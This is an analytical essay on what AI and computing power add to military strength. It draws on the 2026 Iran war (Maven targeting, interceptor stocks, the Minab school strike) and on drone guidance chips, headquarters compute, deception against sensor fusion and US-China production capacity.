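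American intelligence assessments from early May suggest that much of Iran's missile arsenal had survived. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that Iran still had about 70 percent of its missiles and mobile launchers and could use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. President Trump said 18 or 19 percent of the missiles had survived.

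Iran had roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, so if it kept 70 percent, it had lost about 750. The Emirates alone had counted 327 incoming missiles by mid-March. Bombing therefore caused a net loss of at most about 420, and fewer after subtracting the missiles fired at Israel and elsewhere. Bombing may have damaged more than that, because Iran repaired some missiles and finished others that were nearly complete.

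So many survived partly because the United States was short of bombs that can penetrate deep bunkers. Commanders wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so they often sealed the entrances of underground sites instead of destroying what was inside. Iran later regained access to about 90 percent of those sites. Better targeting software would not have helped with the bomb shortage.

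The war aims remain largely unmet. The government in Tehran survived. In August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the nuclear programme was unresolved and that Washington had turned to economic pressure. The Strait of Hormuz, which was open before the war, is still dangerous. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

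Steckler concludes that Maven made strikes much faster and more numerous, but that this has not led to strategic success. He compares target counts to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor guide to who was winning. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, similarly argues in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

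The best reply is that the war isn't over and the economic damage may still force concessions. In May the White House said the blockade was costing Iran $500 million a day. The CIA estimated at the time that Iran could last three to four months before facing more severe hardship, and one American official thought it could last far longer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). Seven months later, Iran still had not accepted American terms. A naval blockade also depends little on AI targeting, so its success would be weak evidence of Maven's value.

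### Interceptors and what they cost

Defending against Iran's missiles used up interceptors that take years to replace. The United States and its partners relied mainly on ground-launched Patriots and THAADs, and warships fired a smaller number of SM-3s. Korte (2026), citing CSIS analysts, reports that about 800 Patriots and 250 THAADs remained in late July. The pre-war stocks were about 2,330 and 452, according to bne IntelliNews' *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more* (2026).

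The table adds figures for SM-3s from Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) and replacement times from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The last two rows list weapons that American forces fired at Iran.

| Weapon | Used | Share of pre-war stock | Time to restore the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | about 1,500 by late July | two thirds | three years or more |
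| THAAD interceptor | about 170–220 by late July | two fifths to a half | three years or more |
| SM-3 interceptor | 130–250 in the first 39 days | a third to three fifths | about two years |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | more than 1,000 by May | about a third | three years or more |
| Stealth cruise missile | about 1,100 by May | a third to a half | several months to a year |

Lockheed Martin makes about 650 Patriot interceptors a year, but the American military received only 172 in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Most of the rest probably went to foreign buyers. Replacing 1,500 would take more than two years if the United States received all of them, and almost nine years at 172 a year. In July the Army expanded its contract to $58 billion over seven years, and Lockheed plans to make 2,000 a year. Officials say the supply of rocket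 motors cannot grow as quickly as Trump has demanded.

The most quoted cost comparison is between a Shahed drone, which costs Iran about $50,000, and a Patriot interceptor, which costs about $4 million. That 80 to 1 ratio exaggerates the defender's disadvantage in two ways. Defenders can shoot down drones with cheaper weapons, and Ukraine's interceptor drones, at under $2,000 each, would reverse the ratio to 25 to 1 in the defender's favour. Iran also spent most of the money for its attacks on missiles. Kelly Grieco, an air power expert quoted by Middle East Eye, estimated that Iran had spent $177–360 million attacking the Emirates by the end of the second day. At $1–2 million each, 165 ballistic missiles account for more than nine tenths of that.

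Park notes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, cited by Hvylya, assumes that defenders fired 2.5 interceptors at each missile, or about 410 in the first two days. If each cost as much as a Patriot, the defence cost $1.6 billion, between five and nine times what Iran spent. The Emirates stopped more than 92 percent of the attacks. Spending that much more than the attacker can be worthwhile for a rich state protecting cities and oil terminals, as long as it has interceptors left.

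Hoffmann estimates that the Emirates used 20 to 40 percent of its ballistic missile interceptors in the first 48 hours of the war. At that rate it would have run out in five to ten days, and running out of interceptors is one of the ways a defence fails in the salvo model. The Gulf states avoided this because Iran's launches fell by almost nine tenths after the second day. If American and Israeli bombing caused most of that fall, it did more to save the defence than any increase in interceptor production could have done in time.

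Park calls the air defence campaign largely successful and says that Iranian attacks did not reduce American operations. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* says that enough weapons remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran. The larger worry is a long war with China, for which the Pentagon has less than 10 percent of the necessary interceptors, according to a Heritage Foundation estimate cited by Defense One (2026). Ukraine is already short of the Patriots it needs to stop Russian ballistic missiles.

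### Drones against ships, bases and data centres

Iran's drones did considerable damage. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones detected over the Emirates between 1 and 8 March. It concludes that Iran used them more to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders fire expensive interceptors than to destroy military targets. A drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers, the most in any attack of the war. A Washington Post investigation found that Iranian air attacks had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American bases.

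In the Strait of Hormuz, the drones gave Iran lasting leverage over the United States. Analysts inside and outside the American government told the Post that drones matter more than missiles for controlling the strait. Workers can build drones in small warehouses that are hard to find. The drones don't have to sink many ships, because one hit can be enough to stop insurers covering tankers. A defence that intercepts 95 percent of drones may protect an airbase well but still not persuade a shipping company to sail.

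Data centres are another civilian target. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as a direct attack on a country's computing power. They compare data centres to airfields, which also house military strength in places an enemy can find and hit. An attacker can stop a data centre without destroying its chips by cutting off its electricity or cooling. The attacks did not stop American targeting, since Maven's use rose sharply during the campaign. But a state that places much of its compute within range of cheap drones must either defend it with interceptors it also needs elsewhere or risk losing it.

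### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and other reports give totals of 170 or more. Most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. It had been in civilian use since long before the war, but American intelligence records still showed it as part of the base, according to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command.

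The role of AI in the Minab school strike is disputed. In March, American officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. According to Klare, the preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not checked adequately. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An unreleased Pentagon review attributes the strike to old intelligence, cuts to civilian harm prevention staff, and reliance on Maven, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was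 a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but the software could still have contributed. An officer who approves a target from the same outdated record is unlikely to spot the mistake, especially with hundreds more targets waiting.

Militaries made such mistakes before AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on outdated maps. Processing targets faster makes these mistakes more frequent. If one target record in 200 is wrong in a way that could kill civilians, staff who process 100 targets a day and catch none of the errors would pass on one every two days. At 1,000 targets a day, they would pass on five errors a day and have a tenth of the time to check each target.

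Software could also help prevent such errors, for example by comparing old records with recent images. Stanley argues that people and machines that check each other will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Checking takes time and people, and the reported staff cuts reduced both.

### What the war says about a war between equals

Iran could not stop American aircraft for long, and it could not attack the factories that supplied them. After suppressing Iran's air defences, American forces switched mostly to short-range bombs, which cost far less than cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. A country such as China would probably attack the satellites, radio links and data centres that Maven depends on. Steckler reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data. The war is therefore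 much better evidence of how fast Maven can work with little interference than of how it would perform under attack.

The failure to meet the war aims doesn't show that AI targeting is useless either. Air campaigns have rarely toppled governments on their own, and a slower campaign without Maven might have achieved less, though nobody can test that. Finding an enemy's launchers an hour earlier could decide a battle in a war between equals, but the United States was going to win most battles in Iran anyway.

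The munitions shortage is more likely to recur in a war with a stronger enemy, which would make it worse. By May the United States had about 1,100 stealth cruise missiles left, and about 2,000 Tomahawks if it had fired a third of its stock. If enemy air defences kept bombers at a distance and each target took one long-range missile, those 3,100 missiles would last about nine days at the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day.

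## What does computing power add to military strength?

American planners had more targets in Iran than long-range weapons, so a bigger data centre would have helped them little. Computing power could matter more elsewhere. It runs the software on drones, the models that headquarters staff use, and the AI that engineers use to write software, design weapons and automate factories. A drone can track a truck with a chip that draws about 10 watts, and a busy headquarters probably needs a few thousand data-centre chips at most. Research and industry could use as much computing power as a country can build, but the claim that this would win wars rests mostly on forecasts.

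### On the weapon

Terminal guidance takes little computing power. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe the usual method, called pixel lock. The software scores each patch of every new video frame for how likely it is to show the target the operator marked, then steers towards the best match. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* adds that image recognition and navigation without satellites can also run on little processing power and memory, if engineers train the model for one predictable job.

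The models are small. Ukraine's have millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models, according to Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026). EDNet, a detector for drone images, for example, has 1.78 million parameters (*EDNet*, 2025). At two bytes each, they fill about 3.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph.

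Engineers can shrink detectors further to fit microcontrollers, the very cheap chips found in household appliances. This means cutting a standard detector to 5–25 percent of its original size, according to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026). The weaker microcontrollers still take several seconds per picture, which is too slow to chase a moving vehicle.

Many Ukrainian drones carry a stronger computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Gupta and Reddie rate it at about one fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) tested a drone detector on the smallest Orin, where it processed 24 pictures a second on 11.4 watts. A drone flying below 30 kilometres an hour usually needs at least 20 a second. At 24 pictures a second, a drone moves about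 35 centimetres between pictures at 30 kilometres an hour and more than a metre at 100. A designer who needs more pictures can choose a simpler model, but one that processed 41 a second in the test scored 4.4 points lower on accuracy.

Weight and power limits keep larger models off small drones. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) gives 5 to 25 watts for edge boards and 300 to 380 watts or more for each data-centre chip. Drone batteries store 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a 15-watt board needs 38 grams of battery for a half-hour flight. A 350-watt chip needs almost 900 grams, which is more than many small drones can lift even without a warhead.

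Sending pictures to a distant computer is usually too slow for a drone in flight. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), the field radio carried about 100 kilobits a second, so one small picture took eight seconds to send. A commercial language model took about two more seconds to answer. In those roughly ten seconds, a drone flying at 30 kilometres an hour travels more than 80 metres. The researchers instead ran everything on the drone, using a mid-sized Orin that weighs about 180 grams with its carrier board and draws 25 watts. It had enough memory for a small language model alongside the vision and navigation software, which the smallest Orin did not.

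Price is a tighter limit for a weapon that flies once. According to *MIRA* (2026), which describes a small research drone, the list price of that mid-sized Orin rose from $599 to $999 in July 2026. The chip now accounts for 69 percent of the drone's cost. Adding it to a $500 FPV drone would triple the price. Even if it raised the arrival rate as much as the $300 guidance module does, each arrival would cost about $2,000, compared with $1,067 for the module. An army therefore has no reason to buy the larger chip for guidance alone.

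A larger chip helps more with searching. From a height of 117 metres, a person covers only a few pixels, so the software has to examine the picture in finer detail or cut it into tiles. The best settings in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) needed 4 to 24 passes through the model for every picture. Even so, both detectors it tested did badly in its clips from 60 metres up, with coverage of 7.5 percent or less. The tests did not show whether height, clothing, posture or the training pictures caused this.

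They also found that a detector tuned to give one false alarm per picture at one location gave up to three at others, a problem that a faster chip would not solve. A detector usually needs training pictures from the new location, and military pictures are scarce. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) had to put every type of military vehicle into the single class "vehicle" to combine two sets of pictures, so a person would still have to decide whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

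A country with few advanced chips can still collect good training images. Gupta and Reddie point to Zhousidun, a Chinese data set for training a detector to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. CSET's *Onboard AI* cautions that models small enough to run on a device are often worse than the best models, and that using them for high-risk work may be inappropriate without extra safeguards.

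### In headquarters

Headquarters staff use language models to summarise reports, search intelligence and draft plans. These models are far larger than those on drones, but some fit on one powerful workstation. The company EdgeRunner sells a model with 20 billion parameters, about 11,000 times as many as EDNet. The company's paper *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the model matched GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on military tasks. The company wrote some of the tests, and the leading models have improved since. Still, a small model could plausibly match a large one on narrow jobs, and a local model keeps working when an enemy destroys the data centre or cuts the connection to it.

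Governments don't publish how much computing their headquarters use, but Maven's busiest days in the Iran war, at about 20 billion tokens each, allow a rough estimate. That is about 231,000 tokens a second. A model performs roughly two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses 200 billion parameters, each token takes 400 billion calculations, and the whole load is about 93 petaFLOPS. (One petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second.)

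Chips do not sustain their rated speed. Clancy and Naugle assume that an H100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, is rated at 4 petaFLOPS, is busy 40 percent of the time when used to run finished models, and delivers a tenth of its rated speed while busy. Each chip would then average 0.16 petaFLOPS, so Maven would need about 580 of them, and a model using a trillion parameters would need about 2,900.

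AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so even the larger figure could be too low. But one commercial data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, has the equivalent of about 255,000 H100s. On this estimate, the heaviest known wartime use of language models would use around 1 percent of that capacity.

Planning and logistics may need even less computing power. Gross's *Comment on Scharre* describes a 1980s program that planned routes for supplies and people in the 1991 Gulf War. It reportedly saved as much money as the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI in 30 years. Any modern phone has more computing power than the computers of that time. Gross expects AI to be useful early on in recruiting, maintaining equipment and reviewing surveillance video.

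Cyber operations are more likely to need large amounts of computing, because many copies of a model can search different parts of a program for flaws at once. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believes it must have the most capable models to stay ahead of competitors. Grossman and Goldman think it matters more to have a model that is good enough for the job and built by people who understand the data. They note that smaller specialised models found some of the same serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest models, found in the spring of 2026.

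A single flaw that only the larger model finds can be enough for a break-in. Finding a flaw is also easier once others have shown that it exists. ScienceBlog reports that RAND analysts think AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it could write software with fewer flaws. An AI system that guards a network would also become a target, and an enemy who took it over could reach everything it protects.

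The bandwidth between a headquarters and its computers can limit an army more than the number of chips it has. Kaluderovic estimates that one high-definition drone video feed uses about 10 megabits a second. A Starlink satellite terminal can send 10 to 30, enough for one to three feeds. An army with hundreds of drones in the air therefore has to process most video close to the front and send back short summaries.

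Kaluderovic suggests giving each battalion a computer in a hardened container with its own power and cooling. Each would cost up to $5 million, as much as 10,000 FPV drones. But if a battalion launched 100 drones a day for a year, the computer would add about $137 to the cost of each drone, less than half the price of a guidance module. That figure assumes the computer survives the year, and a container full of warm electronics near the front is an obvious target.

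More computing power doesn't mean that a central headquarters should make every decision, because headquarters and frontline units each know things the other doesn't. RAND therefore expects armies to keep "mission command", under which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) similarly argues that an advantage in decision-making will depend less on how much information a system can process than on whether people and machines together can understand it.

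### Measuring national power in zettaFLOPS

Clancy and Naugle propose a way to measure a country's power in AI. They compare it to air power, which depends on how many aircraft a country has and how modern they are. Their measure combines the country's total computing power in zettaFLOPS, each equal to a million petaFLOPS, with counts of its frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. They also calculate what share of the computing power and what share of the models the country itself controls.

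At the Abilene site, for example, 255,000 H100 equivalents are rated at 1.02 zettaFLOPS. Clancy and Naugle note that training has recently taken up about 70 percent of data-centre capacity, and they assume that chips used for training are busy 80 percent of the time. With the remaining 30 percent of capacity running finished models, 0.69 zettaFLOPS are in use. Memory can't supply data as fast as the chips can process it, so they assume that a tenth of this, or 0.069 zettaFLOPS, is delivered. They say the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, so the result could vary thirtyfold.

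The method gives sensible training times. The largest training run in the 2025 data took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which Abilene could finish in about 100 days. The estimates were between 0.69 and 1.76 times the reported training times, and about right on average.

Other parts are much rougher. The researchers assume that five frontier models make up a generation, a number they admit is arbitrary. They base future requirements on the median notable model of 2025, which used less than a hundredth as much computing as the largest. They also leave out improvements in training methods, which could let a country do more with the same chips.

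The table puts the figures so far on one scale.

| Use | Approximate number of H100 chips |
|---|---|
| The mid-sized Orin on one drone | 0.025 |
| Ten million drones, each with that Orin | 250,000 |
| Maven on its busiest days | 600–2,900 |
| The Abilene data centre | 255,000 |
| The 11 large data centres that Clancy and Naugle list | 3 million |

The second row assumes Ukraine puts the chip on every drone it makes in a year. Together, those chips would have about the same rated speed as one large data centre. The comparison is approximate because the two figures measure slightly different kinds of arithmetic.

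Comparing the two by total zettaFLOPS also leaves out how soon each would affect the fighting. Ten million guided drones would have an immediate effect at the front, while the Abilene site would have none until somebody used it to produce something useful to an army, such as better software or a list of targets. Clancy and Naugle assume that national power in AI rises with computing power, but their model can't test this because it is a diagram of causes rather than a simulation.

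To expand its computing power, a country needs more chips, electricity, cooling water and skilled staff, and some of these take longer to increase than others. Growth continues until one runs short. An opponent can then do the most damage by targeting the scarcest one with drones, cyber attacks or trade restrictions.

### The argument for a decisive lead

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a remark that opens *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He did not explain how. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible mechanism, in which advanced AI speeds up physical production in stages.

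In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that better direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build factories that make more robots, doubling the whole stock about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks. Nobody has yet built the technology for that stage, but the argument for a military advantage depends only on the second.

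Fast doubling turns a short lead in time into a large lead in size. If two countries follow the same path but one starts earlier, the leader will be ahead by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If industry doubles every year, a 19-month lead makes the leader's industry three times as large as its rival's. Under the square law, that is enough to cancel the ninefold advantage in quality from RAND's example. In an ordinary economy growing at 3 percent a year, the same lead would make the leader's industry about 5 percent larger.

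If both countries' economies double at the same steady pace, the ratio between them stays the same. Forethought's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, for instance because a larger economy can run more AI researchers. Suppose one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. Then dY/dt = kY², so 1/Y falls by the same amount for both in any period. When the larger economy reaches 4, the smaller has reached only 1.33. When the larger reaches 20, the smaller is at 1.8, and the leader produces more than 90 percent of their combined output without attacking anyone.

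This result depends on each country growing only from its own resources. If the smaller country can copy the leader's methods or buy its robots, the gap grows more slowly or stops growing. To prevent this, the leader would have to withhold its technology from the rest of the world for long enough to build its lead, and give up the profits from selling it.

The evidence for the first step of the argument, that AI can do research, is strongest in software. Grossman and Goldman argue that language models have become such powerful programmers because there is a great deal of code to learn from and a computer can easily check whether a program works. Mathematics also allows automatic checking, and AI has advanced quickly there too. Mythos's discovery of serious, long-unnoticed software flaws is directly relevant to war, since finding such flaws is an important part of attacking and defending networks.

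Better programmers would also help with drones, because engineers have to keep changing the drones' software as the enemy adapts. But AI has much less data to learn from in weapons design. A missile engineer needs results from wind tunnels and test firings, many of which are secret, and each new test takes time and money. Grossman and Goldman regard the lack of good data as a fundamental limit on AI in warfare. There is also much more evidence that AI can write a factory's software than that it can run the factory without people.

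### Factories, organisations and rivals

Faster research speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a new missile takes two years to design and three years to test and put into production. If AI cut the design time to two weeks, the missile would take about three years instead of five. To gain much more, AI would have to speed up testing, building and equipping factories, and obtaining materials. A robot factory would also have to wait for a grid connection, as data centres do. Forethought's yearly doubling applies only after robots can do all of this work, including building the power stations.

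Military organisations also change slowly. Gross notes that the American army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater program, both intended to link many vehicles and sensors into one system, collapsed because they were too complex. The Pentagon is one of the largest organisations in the world, and its routines have developed over generations. Gross thinks that a big change in how it fights may not happen without a crisis.

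Part of this objection has weakened since Gross made it in late 2024. Gross described the war in Ukraine as more or less conventional, but drones have since come to cause most of the casualties. AI that writes software well should also make complex systems somewhat less difficult. The organisational problem remains, because better software does not make the armed services share their data with each other.

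Rivals can often catch up in technology. Germany had the most advanced military technology at the start of the Second World War, but the United States had overtaken it by the end. Gross attributes this to science, talent and factories that the United States already had and could put to military use. Gupta and Reddie note that, more recently, Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with American export limits.

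A leader can sometimes stay ahead of its imitators, though. Grossman and Goldman give the example of Google, which built its own systems in the 2000s for storing and analysing data on a scale nobody else could match. Competitors got similar tools only when others released free versions, and by then Google was using the next generation. A country that uses its AI to improve that AI might keep its lead in the same way. This depends largely on whether the leader improves its methods faster than they leak, and nobody can measure either rate well in advance.

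### Hiding, finding and missing information

RAND's analysts also doubt that more computing power would let an army see everything on the battlefield. Generals have predicted for decades that armies would be able to do so. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) quotes one who expected in the 1990s that it would be possible to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of this century.

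A major obstacle is sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture. Suppose a satellite, a radar and a listening post each report 10 objects in the same area. The software must work out which reports refer to the same object. There are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match the three lists. With 20 objects there are about 6 × 10³⁶. A one-zettaFLOPS computer that checked one arrangement per calculation would need about 190 million years to try them all. Adding a twenty-first object would multiply that time by 441.

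In practice, software rules out impossible matches, such as one that would require a truck to drive at 500 kilometres an hour, and looks for a good answer instead of the best one. Matching two lists is easy, but matching three or more is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best answer in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Shortcuts often work well on ordinary cases, so NP-hardness alone doesn't protect a hidden army. But the army can create cases in which the shortcuts fail. RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal proposed "fog of war machines" for this purpose, and RAND's 2026 report develops the idea. Such a system would plan deception continuously. It would position decoys, send false radio traffic, move units when no satellite is overhead and occasionally reveal a real unit to make the enemy trust the wrong picture. In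 the matching example, ten decoys would raise the number of objects from 10 to 20.

The hider also has better data. An army knows exactly where its own forces are and what they look like to a radar, so it can test its deceptions before using them. The enemy has only noisy and perhaps false reports. Geist and Blumenthal write that armies used to plan deception unsystematically, and that commanders were reluctant to commit forces to tricks that might fail. Software could reduce the resources that deception requires and make it more routine.

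Sometimes the information a computer needs is missing. If a tank is in one of two identical shelters and no sensor can see inside, even the most powerful computer can only assign each shelter a 50 percent chance. It could suggest where to send a drone to look, but somebody would still have to get the drone there. RAND applies the same point even to a superintelligent AI. Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* summarises a similar argument, that an opponent who moves often and uses difficult terrain can keep avoiding detection despite better sensors.

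Some evidence favours the side searching for targets. An earlier RAND report examined patterns designed to make image-recognition software miss an object. It found that they pose less danger to the American military than academic research suggests, because designing one requires detailed knowledge of the system it is meant to fool. Combining different kinds of sensors reduced the danger further. However, the report covers only one kind of trick, and it considered simpler methods, such as ordinary camouflage, more practical. A deception planner could use those methods in bulk.

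Few studies have measured how well people or software detect deception. In an early American experiment, *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) compared software with human staff in a simulated battle in which the enemy attempted nine feints. The software identified four and the staff three. Both missed most of the feints even though they could see every unit on the map. Nine feints are far too few to show which was better. Modern AI might do much better, but it would still have to infer the enemy's intentions.

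Successful deception can also endanger civilians. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, discusses who is responsible when a deceived army strikes the wrong place.

RAND concludes that AI should encourage the American military to use "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Only some of these would use much computing power, because mass depends mostly on factories and mission command depends on giving local units the authority to act.

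### Where the comparison with steel and oil holds

Like steelmaking capacity, computing capacity takes years to build, needs a large supply of energy, serves civilian industry in peacetime and can switch to military work in a war. A data centre is probably easier to convert than a car factory, because it can run different software the next day.

Data centres are also large, fixed targets, as steelworks and oil refineries were for bombers in the Second World War. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another drone damaged one in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that the strikes caused outages across the region. Iran later threatened to destroy a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not do so.

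The comparison between computing power and industrial capacity is weakest for weapons. An army that wants ten times as many tanks needs about ten times as much steel, but to field ten times as many guided drones it needs ten times as many edge chips and no additional model training. A small state that can train or steal one good target-detection model gets most of the benefit.

Oil is a better comparison for running large models. Each question to a model uses computing power, as each flight uses fuel, and the service stops when the supply does. But a country can't store computing power for a war as it can store oil. An ally can, however, supply it over a cable in less than a second, without tankers. Within months of the invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved more than ten petabytes of government and other data to foreign cloud companies, so Russian missiles could no longer destroy it by hitting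 servers in Ukraine. Ukraine now depends on those companies and on its connections to them.

The benefit of extra steel was also fairly predictable, since a country with twice as much could build roughly twice as many ships if it had the shipyards and workers. Twice as much computing power might produce a much better AI model, or one that is only slightly better if the task is limited mainly by data. If AI learns to automate the building of factories, computing power used for research could bring far greater benefits than steel ever did. So far, the military uses of AI that have worked in Ukraine and Iran need only a small share of the computing power that the largest economies already have.

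## Who could outproduce whom in a long war today?

The United States and its suppliers make far more AI chips than China can. This is America's largest industrial lead over China, but it may count for less in a war than it seems to in peacetime if the military uses of AI that work today need little computing power. China makes far more of most other things a long war would use up, including small drones, ships, and the batteries and metals that go into weapons. America's allies narrow this gap a great deal, but several of the most useful ones are within range of Chinese missiles.

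### AI chips

Nvidia supplies as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei, its main Chinese rival, 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times faster. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Nvidia's output is 23 million and Huawei's is 880,000, so Huawei adds less than 4 percent as much computing power.

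The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, reaches almost the same figure. It assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, which it considered very aggressive. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make that many, but Huawei's share of computing power stayed tiny because Nvidia also made more and faster chips.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach about 11 percent. Chinese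 factories also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they fit about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

China is making more progress in software. Most developers write AI programs in a free toolkit called PyTorch, and Huawei now offers a plug-in that lets PyTorch programs run on its chips. Bruegel thinks China can close the software gap, although Chinese developers still report serious problems.

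For the military uses of AI seen so far, China's chip shortage is less serious than these ratios suggest. Huawei's output this year has the computing power of more than three Abilene data centres, or about 300 times what Maven needed on its busiest days in the Iran war, using the higher estimate. The shortage would hurt China much more if large-scale AI research turned out to decide wars.

America's lead also depends on Taiwan, which China claims. The island makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). A blockade or invasion would leave American data centres with the chips they already have but few new ones. China would lose less because it already has to rely increasingly on its own factories.

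TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but only one of the six it had planned was running in May. In July it raised its planned American investment to $265 billion and its planned number of chip and packaging plants to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). A 2024 projection put Arizona's share of the world's most advanced chip production at about a fifth by 2030 (Michigan Public, 2025). The later investments could raise that share, but most production would still be in Taiwan for years.

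### Older chips, drones and raw materials

Weapons mostly use older chips, with features of about 28 nanometres or more. These made up 88 percent of all chips sold in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). China made 34 percent of them in 2024 and could make more than 38 percent by 2030. A 38 percent share would not give China the control of this market that Steckler writes it is on track to gain, but China could come closer to control if its subsidised firms undercut foreign ones until they close.

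China dominates the small drone market. Steckler puts its share at over 80 percent of the world market and 90 percent of the American commercial market. *No Solvency, No Security*, an American Affairs article by an employee of the weapons maker Anduril, cites a Pentagon estimate that the United States can build only 100,000 drones a year. Ukraine makes that many FPV drones in four or five days.

The same article cites a claim that China could build a billion armed drones a year without slowing its economy. That number is almost certainly too high. A billion drones carrying one kilogram of explosive each would need a million tonnes, while Russia's annual output of about 4.5 million shells, at roughly 7 kilograms each, contains about 32,000 tonnes. But even 1 percent of the claimed number would match Ukraine's current drone output.

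American drones cost more than Ukrainian ones partly because of wages. A drone maker in Kyiv told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. The United States also restricts Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this makes American drones "literally 100 times more expensive", which is probably an exaggeration.

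Experience also lowers costs. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the labour needed for each aircraft falls by a fixed percentage every time total output doubles. If the reduction is 20 percent, labour after n doublings is 0.8ⁿ of its starting level. A country that has built 100 times as many drones as its rival is 6.6 doublings ahead, so it would need about 23 percent as much labour per drone. But a newcomer can also learn quickly. If American companies had built 100,000 drones and then built another 1.5 million, those four doublings would reduce labour per drone by 59 percent.

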